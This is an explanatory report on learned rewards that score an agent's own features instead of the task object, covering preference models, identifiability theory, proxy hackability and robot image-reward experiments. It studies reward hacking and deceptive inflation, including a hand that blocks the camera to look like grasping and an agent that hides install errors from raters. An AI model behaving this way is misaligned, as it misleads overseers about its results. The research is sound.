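# Learned rewards that track the agent instead of the task object

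## What a learned reward is and when it tracks the agent

A learned reward is a model, trained on human judgements or examples, that scores what an artificial agent does. Engineers use the score to train the agent or to choose among actions it might take. In the failure described here, one of many, the score tracks the agent itself (where a robot's arm is, how long or confident a text is) when the designer wanted a change in something else, such as a puck's position on a table, the correctness of an answer or the contents of a database.

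In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training shifts the policy towards whatever behaviour earned more reward, and the designer's intention affects training only through that reward.

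Writing a reward by hand is harder than it looks. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) argues for learning the reward instead, because it is unclear how to express "the table is clean" as a function of a robot's sensors, but a person can usually tell a better attempt from a worse one. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), adds that a backflip reward that took two hours to write by hand produced a less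 elegant flip.

The true reward is the score the designer actually wants. Researchers know it exactly only in simulations and in tasks with checkable answers. Everywhere else, they use the learned reward in its place.

### Five sources of learned reward

Comparisons between pairs are the commonest kind of human feedback. A person sees two short clips, or two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. Training then fits a reward so that the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores, predicts those choices:

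$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

R(A) is the learned reward summed over every step of clip A. Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The formula uses only the difference between the totals, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change the probability. Training a model against a reward learned from human preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

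When expert demonstrations are available, a classifier called the discriminator can supply the reward. It learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent's reward increases with the probability the discriminator assigns to its behaviour being the expert's. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) gives a typical formula, r = −ln(1 − D), where D is that probability. The reward is 0.69 at D = 0.5 and 2.30 at D = 0.9. The discriminator and the agent's policy train in alternation. The discriminator can use any visible difference between the expert and the agent, even one unrelated to the task.

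A designer can also supply a picture of the finished task and reward the agent for making the camera image resemble it. Distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of resemblance, since similar scenes can have very different pixels. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) therefore uses the negative distance between compressed encodings of the two images as the reward. If the goal picture includes the robot's arm, an arm in the wrong place can also lower the reward.

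Progress rewards estimate from images or video how far a task has advanced. They need labels, and the easiest to obtain come from each frame's position in the video. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that many methods treat later frames of a successful video as closer to completion. *Large Reward Models* (2026) does this with recordings from 24 sources, sampling each recording at eleven evenly spaced moments and labelling them from 0.0 to 1.0. Both the object and the arm have usually moved by the later frames.

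Lastly, engineers can prompt an existing language model to grade the agent's output or choose between two outputs. For robots, they can use vision-language models, which take images as well as text, in the same way. This takes few resources, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward inherits the judge's blind spots and its biases toward certain language.

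### Agent features, object features and a two-way test

A learned reward maps an input to a number, and the input can be divided into two groups of features. Agent features (b) describe the actor. They include pose, joint speed and appearance, or in text, length, tone, stated confidence and the agent's own report of what it did. Object features (o) describe what the task is meant to change, which could be a puck's position, a drawer's angle or whether an answer is correct. The reward is then a function r(b, o), and one can ask which group of features changes its value.

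The test is to change b while holding o fixed, then change o while holding b fixed, and compare how much the score changes in each case. Each half is a matched-pair test, which compares two inputs that differ in only one feature. This report combines the two halves to compare evidence from very different systems, but the combination is not an established procedure.

In this example, a robot arm has to push a puck to a mark on a tabletop. The controlled experiments with rewards learned from images also use this task. The table gives invented scores for two learned rewards.

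| Arm | Puck | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| at the start | at the start | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| at the mark | at the start | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| at the start | at the mark | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| at the mark | at the mark | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Reward 1 tracks the puck, because it rises by 0.80 when only the puck moves and by 0.05 when only the arm moves. Reward 2 tracks the arm, because it rises by 0.70 when only the arm moves and by 0.10 when only the puck moves. In ordinary recordings of pushing, though, the arm and puck move together, so nearly all the data resemble the top and bottom rows, where the two rewards are almost equal. A policy trained on Reward 2 can get a reward of 0.80 by moving its arm to the mark without moving the puck.

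The comparison is fair only if the arm and the puck move by similar amounts. Here each moves the full distance it covers in a successful run. Comparing a small arm movement with the puck's full movement would make Reward 2 look sound. Rewards also use different scales, such as a distance between encoded images or a progress estimate from 0 to 1, so only the ratio of the two changes in reward can be compared across models (7 to 1 in favour of the arm for Reward 2, 16 to 1 in favour of the puck for Reward 1). The two middle rows show unusual scenes that may never have appeared in the model's training data. A low score for a puck at the mark with no arm nearby might therefore reflect unfamiliarity more than reliance on the arm. The high score in the second row matters more in practice, because a policy trained to maximize the reward will lead to that scene.

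The published work closest to the test is a teaching method from *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026). It replays a fixed robot motion while a person edits the scene, so that only the moved object can explain the edit. In one experiment, the robot had to avoid passing over a laptop that stood beside a harmless cup. When the training examples varied only the robot's path, all four models compared penalised the area where the laptop and cup had both stood, instead of tying the penalty to the laptop. When the laptop moved and the robot's path stayed the same, one model learned something close to the intended penalty, two penalised too wide an area and the fourth still failed. The researchers generated the examples themselves and have not yet run a user study, so the result is evidence about which rewards such data can identify, but only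 weak evidence about how ordinary people would give corrections. It suggests that varying the object is necessary but, for some models, not enough.

### When agent features deserve reward

Some tasks, such as a backflip, a dance or a gait, are about how the agent moves and involve no object. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to run forward on one leg, and a reward that ignored the legs would have been useless for that. In another task, they asked raters to prefer clips in which a walking robot called Ant was standing upright. The human comparisons then worked better than comparisons computed from the true reward, apparently because of this instruction.

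Agent features can also matter when the task involves an object. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, a paper on reward models for robots, used a benchmark whose human evaluators explained their preferences with reasons such as grasp stability, dangerous contact or shortcuts. For example, a robot that delivers a cup correctly but whips its arm past someone's face should lose points.

So a learned reward can depend on b without being wrong. It is wrong when its score changes with b where the true reward would not change, or would change much less, and the problem is worst when the score also barely responds to o. Acceptable and faulty dependence on b can be hard to tell apart, as one task in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) shows. A simulated arm has to reach a target, and the true reward consists of the distance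 to the target and a penalty on the size of the arm's actions. The reward should therefore depend on the arm's effort but not on its joint speed. Joint speed was weakly correlated with success in the training data, which makes it a spurious feature, meaning one that accompanies success without causing it. The learned reward gave credit for speed, and the policy trained on it folded its arm and spun.

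Outside simulation, somebody has to decide which agent features deserve credit before the two-way test can show that a reward is faulty. Courtesy in conversation is an example. Most people would want a customer-service model to lose points for rudeness even when its answer is right, but Wang and colleagues list "politeness inflation" among the ways language models exploit their rewards. The disagreement is over how much courtesy to reward.

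### How the split carries over to text

The distinction between agent features and object features works about as well for a language model that acts on something outside the conversation as it does for a robot. The model's sentence "I have updated the customer's record" is an agent feature, the record is an object feature, and a tester can change either without changing the other.

The agent's behavior is harder to separate from the task object when the output is a plain answer. Some cases are clear. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on making reward models more robust, has a taxonomy of bad answers that includes citations of fake cases, Latin maxims without substance and fluent responses that are factually wrong, all of which present poor content impressively. But a puck exists apart from the arm that pushes it, whereas an answer is itself the product. Two hundred extra words either tell the reader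 something or waste the reader's time, and both affect how good the answer is. The same taxonomy includes dropping appropriate caveats from legal advice, which makes the text sound more confident (a change in b) and also turns a true claim into one that is too strong (a change in o). A shift in score after a stylistic edit is therefore weaker evidence that the reward tracks the agent than the same shift after someone moves a robot's arm, unless the tester has checked that the edit preserved the content.

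Agreement with the user doesn't fit neatly into the split between agent and task object either, because it is a relation between the agent and the user. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. The answer "The contract is void" agrees with one user and contradicts another, even though the words and the contract are the same. To test whether a reward tracks agreement, a tester holds the question and answer fixed, changes a third variable, the user's stated opinion, and checks whether the score changes. Some change is legitimate, because the right answer to some questions depends on the user. Someone who dislikes fish should get a different restaurant recommendation, but not a different answer to a sum.

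### The hand that only appeared to grasp

The best-known early case comes from the 2017 work on human preferences and is described in OpenAI's post. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and human raters watched clips and chose the better attempts. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it looked to the raters as if it were holding the object. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. OpenAI published an animation but no counts, so the case shows that this can happen but not how often.

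The raters' approval depended on the hand's position rather than the state of the object. The reward model may still have done its job perfectly, since it had to predict what the raters would prefer, and they preferred the hovering hand. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) attributes the case to the flat images, in which the raters could not tell the two situations apart.

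Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalised this kind of rater error in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Let G be the true total reward of a stretch of behaviour, and G_obs the total a rater would expect after seeing only part of what happened. The overestimation error is G_obs − G when that is positive and zero otherwise. For the hovering hand, G is low and G_obs is high. They proved that if each state of the world always produces the same observation, then a policy that maximises the average of G_obs is optimal by the standards of RLHF, even with unlimited comparisons. Their model of the rater is idealised, but the result strongly suggests that more clips from the same camera would not have helped.

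The raters may instead be right and the reward model wrong. Casper and colleagues note that reward models can generalise badly "even from correctly-labeled training data", because many different functions fit the same labels. In the spinning arm example, Tien and colleagues computed the preference labels from the true reward, so no human rater could have been fooled. They call the result reward misidentification, meaning that the learned reward predicts held-out judgements well but the policy trained on it scores badly on the true reward.

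The score follows the agent in both errors, so the two-way test cannot separate them, but showing the same matched pair to the original raters can. If the raters also favour the hovering hand, the error is in the labels, and the raters need a better view or more time to look. If they favour the real grasp but the model scores the hovering hand higher, better raters will not help, and the model needs examples in which the hand's position does not indicate whether the object is grasped. Both errors can occur in one system. For example, raters may slightly overrate confident answers, and a model fitted to their choices may then exaggerate that preference.

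### Related failures

Three other terms overlap with this failure.

- Reward hacking occurs when optimisation raises the learned or hand-written score while true performance falls, as Wang and colleagues define it, so it is something a policy does with any flaw it finds, whereas tracking the agent is one specific flaw, present in the reward before any policy trains on it.
- In goal misgeneralization the reward is correct throughout training and the policy still learns to pursue something that merely accompanied it, which Tien and colleagues contrast with their own case, where the reward itself is wrong.
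- Reward tampering means interfering with the machinery that produces the score, for instance by hijacking the computer that stores it, to take an example from Krakovna and colleagues, while an agent that exploits an arm-tracking reward leaves the machinery alone and collects what it pays.

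## Theory: why training data can leave the choice open

In recordings of pushing, the arm and the puck usually move together. With only two features correlated in this way, we can calculate which one training will favour and by how much.

### One equation for two weights

Let b be the distance the arm travels during a clip and o the distance the puck moves towards its mark, with o = 1 for a full success. Suppose the arm travels three units for every unit the puck moves in every training clip, so b = 3o. The learned reward for a clip is a weighted sum, R = w_b·b + w_o·o, and training fits the two weights to noisy human preferences between clips.

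If the puck moves Δo further in clip A than in clip B, the arm travels 3Δo further, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big((3w_b + w_o)\,\Delta o\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The weights appear only in the sum 3w_b + w_o. If raters prefer a full success to a clip in which nothing moves 88% of the time, the sum must be 2, because σ(2) ≈ 0.88. If raters never made mistakes, the fitted sum would grow without limit, so their mistakes are useful here. But however many such clips the raters compare, their preferences don't determine how the 2 is divided between arm and puck. Every row below fits the preferences equally well.

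| w_b | w_o | Full success (b = 3, o = 1) | Arm alone (b = 3, o = 0) | Puck alone (b = 0, o = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The first row is the true reward in this example. The reward in the last row is higher when the arm misses the puck than when it succeeds.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, arrives at the weights in the second row. It adjusts each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the error, and since b is always three times o, each step moves w_b three times as far as w_o. If both weights start at zero, w_b therefore stays three times w_o. Substituting this into 3w_b + w_o = 2 gives w_o = 0.2 and w_b = 0.6. With these weights, an arm that travels its usual distance without touching the puck scores 1.8 out of 2.

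That 90% depends on the units, the number of readings and the starting weights. If b and o were equal, gradient descent would split the credit evenly and the arm alone would score 1, which is still half the reward for no result. But nine arm readings, each equal to o, would together get 90% of the credit again. An arm usually fills more of a camera image than a puck does, so something similar may happen with images, though the arithmetic doesn't carry over exactly because a neural network is not a weighted sum. Training on these clips never changes the quantity w_b − 3w_o, so a model that starts with other weights, for instance from earlier training on other data, keeps whatever bias it had.

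### What optimisation adds

The agent controls its arm directly but can move the puck only by touching it in the right way. Suppose an episode leaves time either to push the puck to the goal (b = 3, o = 1) or to wave the arm over ten units without touching the puck (b = 10, o = 0). With weights of 0.6 on b and 0.2 on o, the learned reward is 2 for pushing and 6 for waving, while the true reward is 2 for pushing and 0 for waving. No training clip had b above 3, so no rater judged waving.

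Tien and colleagues observed this drift in simulation, where training drove policies such as the spinning arm away from the data used to learn the reward. A real reward model might level off beyond b = 3, which would make waving less attractive. Even then, the arm's usual movement earns 1.8, and an agent scores higher by leaving the puck alone if the penalty for the extra effort of pushing is above 0.2.

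### Why held-out accuracy misses it

Engineers normally test a learned reward on comparisons kept out of training. If the arm also travels three units per unit of puck movement in those comparisons, the rewards in all four rows of the table give the same probability for every pair, so they have the same accuracy. A larger test set measures that accuracy more precisely but still can't distinguish the rewards.

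Correlations in real data are rarely perfect. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) took answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and generated preferences from a reward that weighted the two scores at one quarter and three quarters. They then varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data.

| Training correlation | Accuracy, same correlation in test | Accuracy, negative correlation in test |
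| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Ordinary test accuracy hardly changes, while accuracy on pairs that break the correlation falls by 6.7 points. Some of the gap between the columns exists even at zero correlation, so the training correlation explains only part of it. Both qualities deserved credit here, so this is evidence about correlated features in general rather than agent features specifically. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary practice.

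Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that unlimited data would solve this version of the problem, because the correlation is never exact. But learning can be slow. In the two-feature example, suppose the arm's travel varies randomly around 3o, with a standard deviation one tenth that of the puck's movement. The data then favour the puck, but early in training gradient descent corrects the split between the weights about 10,000 times more slowly than it learns their sum. A model can reach its final test accuracy long before the split is right.

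Adding more data of the same kind therefore helps little. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that standard methods improved only marginally as the number of comparisons rose from 200 to 2,000, and attributes this to extra samples reinforcing the reliance on spurious features. "Reinforcing" may be too strong, because when the correlation is exact, extra comparisons help determine the sum of the weights but don't change how it is split between the features.

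### Comparisons that break the tie

Any pair of clips in which the arm's extra travel is not three times the puck's helps determine w_b and w_o. The most practical pair is probably a full success and a near miss in which the arm makes the whole movement but the puck stays put. The arm's contribution cancels, so the preference depends only on w_o. The reward that gradient descent found predicts that raters will choose the success 55% of the time. If they choose it 88% of the time, w_o must be 2, and since 3w_b + w_o is also 2, w_b must be 0. One kind of pair is enough, but raters need to compare many pairs of that kind because each judgement is noisy.

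Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's general condition, which is sufficient but not strictly necessary, is that every combination of the relevant features has some chance of appearing in the data. They tested what happens without it on a dialogue dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, each on prompts written for that purpose. When the raters' criterion always matched the prompt type in training, accuracy on mismatched examples was just below 55%, close to guessing, even for a model designed to disregard the prompt type. Accuracy rose for all three models as they added mismatched examples to the training data.

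Another approach is to collect data from several environments. A theorem in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) shows that the relevant features can then be recovered, up to a reversible re-coding, if the environments differ only in how the spurious features arise, the reward depends on the relevant features in the same way in all of them, and some further technical conditions hold. For the puck, one might record robots with different arms, so that the ratio of arm travel to puck movement varies. The theorem would not apply if raters also judged the robots differently.

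If no such data exist, the agent can still be cautious. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) studies linear rewards like the one above and constructs a case where the policy built on the best-fitting reward fails because the data barely cover the best action. In the same case, the error goes to zero for a pessimistic policy, which judges each option by the lowest score consistent with the data. In the puck example, a full success scores 2 in every row of the table, while the arm alone scores anywhere from 0 to 3. A pessimistic agent would therefore push the puck, but it would also avoid any better method that no rater had seen.

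### What demonstrations leave undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, without comparisons. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and noted that a key issue is that many such rewards exist. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal (*Learning from humans*, The Gradient). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward.

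Demonstrations of an arm pushing a puck to a mark fit both a reward for the puck reaching the mark and a reward for the arm reaching it, since pushing the puck there is one way to get the arm there. An algorithm could rule out the second reward only by assuming that the expert would have used every equally good route, including those that miss the puck.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what several kinds of data leave open. One recurring ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds a term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

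$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here a is the action, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. In a fixed environment, the added terms largely cancel along a path, so the optimal policy stays the same.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays open |
| --- | --- |
| Behaviour of an optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
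| Full policy of an expert who errs more often when the mistake costs less | Shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible results of one action that keep its average |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with an equal Φ in all starting states, and rewards for transitions the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of all possible clips | Only rewards for impossible transitions |

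The last row is consistent with the two-feature example because the theorem has raters compare every possible clip, including clips where the arm moves alone. In the example, raters only saw the arm and the object move together, so even unlimited comparisons left open how the reward was split between them. Better coverage can therefore resolve the ambiguity in comparisons, but some ambiguity remains with demonstrations, however much data there is.

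These results assume a finite environment and a person who behaves exactly as the algorithm models people. The result for comparisons depends heavily on the noise having the Bradley-Terry form, because the frequency of mistakes shows how much better one clip is than another. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people won't fit such a model perfectly, and they leave finite datasets to future work.

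### Rewards that absorb the environment's dynamics

Shaping does no harm in the environment where the reward was learned, but it can be disastrous in others. Suppose a machine has two buttons: "right" moves the puck onto the mark or keeps it there, and "left" moves it off or keeps it off. The true reward is 1 whenever the agent acts while the puck is on the mark. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 and the shaping potential Φ be 1 when the puck is on the mark and 0 otherwise.

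| Puck before | Button | True reward | Shaping term | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off the mark | right | 0 | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| off the mark | left | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| on the mark | right | 1 | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 | 0.9 |
| on the mark | left | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

The learned reward is 0.9 for pressing right and 0 for pressing left, wherever the puck is. It depends only on the agent's action, yet it produces perfect behaviour on this machine. If someone swaps the wires, the agent will still press right, which will keep the puck off the mark for ever.

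In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) show that an unrestricted reward learned with a discriminator tends towards this kind of solution. At its optimum, it scores each action by how good that action was in the training environment, and in several of their experiments such a reward only encouraged copying the expert. They address this by making the reward depend only on the current state and putting the shaping in a separate term. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment meets a technical condition on how states connect, then a state-only reward that gives optimal behaviour in training gives it under all other dynamics too. Only state-only rewards have that guarantee. In deterministic environments, the method can recover the true reward up to a constant.

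Restricting the reward to depend only on the state works for the two buttons, since such a reward can't depend on button presses. It doesn't help with the arm and the puck, because the arm's position and speed are part of the state, just as the puck's position is. It also rules out legitimate penalties on effort, which depend on actions.

Fu and colleagues note that a plain discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere once the agent imitates the expert perfectly. The resulting reward is the same for all behaviour, so every policy is optimal, as with a reward of zero. Before that point, the discriminator tends to rely on spurious differences between expert and agent, as Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) argue in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*.

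### How good a proxy has to be

A designer who can't get the true reward might settle for a stand-in, or proxy, that is at least safe to increase. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

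In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Here, a proxy can safely omit rooms only if they are together worth no more than any single room it includes.

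That robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but most learning agents choose actions with probabilities that can vary smoothly. For them the result is much more restrictive. If the set of policies includes all small variations around some policy, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that score every policy the same. Limiting the set to policies that do well on the proxy doesn't help.

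In the two-feature example, a policy change that adds 1 to the arm's average travel and subtracts 0.5 from the puck's movement raises the learned reward by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 1. A change that raises the learned reward and lowers the true one exists whenever one reward's weights are not a positive multiple of the other's, and a set that includes small changes in every direction will contain one.

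But the definition counts a learned reward as hackable however small its error is. With w_b = 0.01 and w_o = 1.97, the learned reward is nearly perfect but still hackable, because adding 1 to the arm's travel and taking 0.001 from the puck's movement raises the learned reward slightly while lowering the true reward by 0.002. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking in practice. The theorem also covers only finite environments and does not show which policies training is likely to find.

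They proved that an unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists for finite lists of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, not all lie on one line. If they do, any two rewards that distinguish between the policies must rank them either identically or in exactly opposite order. Data with b = 3o also lie on a line, so a reward for the arm and a reward for the puck look identical there.

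*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the original definition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes a looser one, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates formally. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the one that produced the training data. Hacking occurs when the policy with the highest proxy reward earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy pushes the puck home half the time and otherwise doesn't move, for an average true reward of 1. The reward with weights of 0.6 and 0.2 correlates perfectly with the true reward under that policy, but the policy that maximizes it waves the arm and earns a true reward of 0, so it counts as hackable. The nearly perfect reward gives waving only 0.1 and a push 2, so it doesn't count as hackable. This definition seems closer to what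 an engineer would worry about, but it needs a reference policy and doesn't count damage that leaves the true reward above the reference policy's.

### Raters who cannot see the outcome

So far the raters have judged correctly. Lang and colleagues study raters with a partial view, using the example of an agent that has installed a graphics driver and may then install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The rater sees only the log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, so if the CUDA installation fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the driver.

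Stopping is worth 1, a successful installation 11, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5, which includes a penalty of 1 for hiding it. Suppose the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees only the driver in the log thinks stopping and a hidden failure are equally likely. The rater then values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| Policy | True average | Average as the rater sees it |
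| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on this rater's preferences selects the policy that hides errors. The same would happen with any rater who thought a hidden failure was less than 83% likely.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The trained policy looks better to raters than the policy with the highest true reward, and raters overestimate its results by more on average (here by 1.5 rather than 0). They also define overjustification, in which raters underestimate the trained policy less than the best one, but it earns a lower true reward. In their second example, an installer prints nothing when it succeeds. If the rater doubts silent successes, the agent learns to produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. Excess length can therefore come from a rater's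 distrust as well as from a preference for long text.

They proved that if training on such preferences picks a policy that is not truly optimal over one that is, the chosen policy must show at least one of the two faults. The theorem assumes that each state has fixed observations and that the rater's belief depends only on what the rater sees. However, a human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities affect which behaviour they prefer. Lang and colleagues also leave out agents that report the outcome directly to the rater, as language models normally do.

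Training can sometimes correct for the rater's limited view if the rater's beliefs are known exactly. In four simulated settings where ordinary training chose a suboptimal policy, accounting for those beliefs produced the optimal policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no preference can distinguish the value of succeeding with errors suppressed from the value of succeeding without suppressing them.

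A limited view also undermines the fix for correlated data. Suppose the camera shows the arm but not the puck, and the rater assumes that a full arm movement means a full success. The rater will then judge the near miss to be as good as the success, so w_o must be 0 and w_b must be 0.67 (the third row of the first table). The comparison therefore moves all the credit to the arm, although it would have moved it all to the puck if the rater had seen the puck.

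## Controlled experiments with rewards learned from images

A robot arm usually covers far more of a camera image than the object it moves, so a reward learned from images may depend more on the arm than on the object, as the reward in the two-feature example did. In a simulator, researchers can read the object's true position and check whether a reward computed from images tracks that position.

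### Reward as distance to a goal picture

A goal-image reward requires a measure of how alike two images are, and an autoencoder can supply one. An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder reduces an image to a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the image from the code alone. Training adjusts both networks until the rebuilt images resemble the originals. A 48-by-48 colour image holds 6,912 numbers and a code might hold six, so the encoder can keep only the information that helps most in rebuilding the image.

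*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* uses a variational autoencoder. Its encoder outputs a small cloud of possible codes for each image, and a penalty during training keeps the clouds close to a standard bell curve. Distances between codes then have a meaning in terms of probability, because the encoder considers a nearby code more likely for the current image than a distant one. Distances from an ordinary autoencoder often led to no meaningful behaviour. In later versions, the reward at time t is the negative squared distance between the code of the current image, z_t, and the code of the goal picture, z_g:

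$$r_t = -\lVert z_t - z_g \rVert^2$$

Nothing in the autoencoder's training refers to the task. If the loss is the squared error in the pixels, a misplaced arm adds much more to it than a misplaced puck, so training pushes the encoder harder to record the arm accurately.

Consider a simplified example, with invented numbers, that compares raw pixels without an encoder. The arm covers 900 pixels and the puck covers 40, and the reward loses 1 point for every pixel that differs from the goal image. An object in the wrong place counts twice, once where it is and once where it should be.

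| Arm | Puck | Pixels that differ | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| matches the goal picture | matches | 0 | 0 |
| matches | elsewhere | 80 | −80 |
| elsewhere | matches | 1,800 | −1,800 |
| elsewhere | elsewhere | 1,880 | −1,880 |

Matching the arm counts 22.5 times as much as matching the puck. The arm's error falls below the puck's only once more than 95% of the arm's pixels overlap with their goal position.

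The highest reward at each step still requires both the arm and the puck to match the goal picture, but moving the puck can lower the total reward over an episode. Suppose the picture shows the arm and the puck in different places, and the agent collects the reward at each of 50 steps. Pushing the puck into place first delays the arm in reaching its own goal position. Each step of delay lowers the total by 1,800 points, while a puck in place adds 80 points a step, or at most 4,000 over the episode. If the delay is three steps or more, the agent loses more than it can gain, so an optimal agent will ignore the puck.

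### Pixel distance on real and simulated robots

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment close to this illustration in *Know Thyself*. Their robot planned by predicting future images and choosing the actions whose predicted result was closest to a goal image. They compared ordinary pixel distance with a version that masks out the robot and measures distance only over the remaining pixels. They could compute the mask from the robot's joint angles and known shape, without having to learn it.

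A controlled experiment tested the two measures alone by giving the planner a perfect simulator in place of a learned prediction model. The planner attempted 100 pushing tasks, with goal pictures that showed the object but no robot. It got the object within 1 cm of its goal in 16% of the tasks with pixel distance and 95% with the masked version. With pixel distance, the planner tended to move the arm out of the picture instead of pushing. Because the goal pictures contain no arm, any visible part of the arm worsens the score, and hiding it is the quickest way to improve that score.

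The same thing happened on a real Franka arm. The team used a prediction model trained on a different robot and changed only the distance measure. The planner succeeded in 0 of 30 pushes with pixel distance and 22 of 30 with the mask, which is good evidence that the arm's pixels caused the failure.

But pixel distance doesn't always fail. When Hu and colleagues tested a simulated robot of the kind their models had trained on, a planner using pixel distance succeeded in 86 of 100 pushes, compared with 92 for the full masked system. That test counted a push as successful within 5 cm instead of 1 cm and allowed ten steps instead of five, which may account for some of the improvement. An imbalance in the pixels therefore makes arm-following likely, but how much this lowers the success rate depends on the task and the success threshold.

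Pixel distance involves no learning, so these results don't show how a learned encoder would behave. An encoder could in principle give the puck more weight than its share of the pixels.

### ROLL: the arm reaches its goal and the puck stays behind

In *ROLL*, Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) tested rewards from an autoencoder on five simulated tasks. A Sawyer arm had to push a puck across an open table, push a puck around a hurdle in two layouts, open a door to a given angle, and lift a ball to a given height and position. The policy worked from 48-by-48 images and never received the object's position. The researchers used that position only to measure how far the object ended up from its position in the goal image. They trained each method with six random seeds and reported the median.

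The baseline was Skew-Fit, a 2019 method then among the best of its kind. It encodes the whole image, computes the reward from that code, and chooses practice goals so that rarely seen scenes come up more often. For a fair comparison, the researchers pretrained its autoencoder on the same images as their own.

Skew-Fit did especially badly with the hurdles. In the goal pictures, the puck was in one corridor and the arm in the other, so moving the arm to its goal position could not also bring the puck to its own. The trained policy moved the arm to its goal position and left the puck where it was. Wang and colleagues say in their text that this "always" happened and in a caption that it "often" did, but they give no count, so the exact frequency is unknown.

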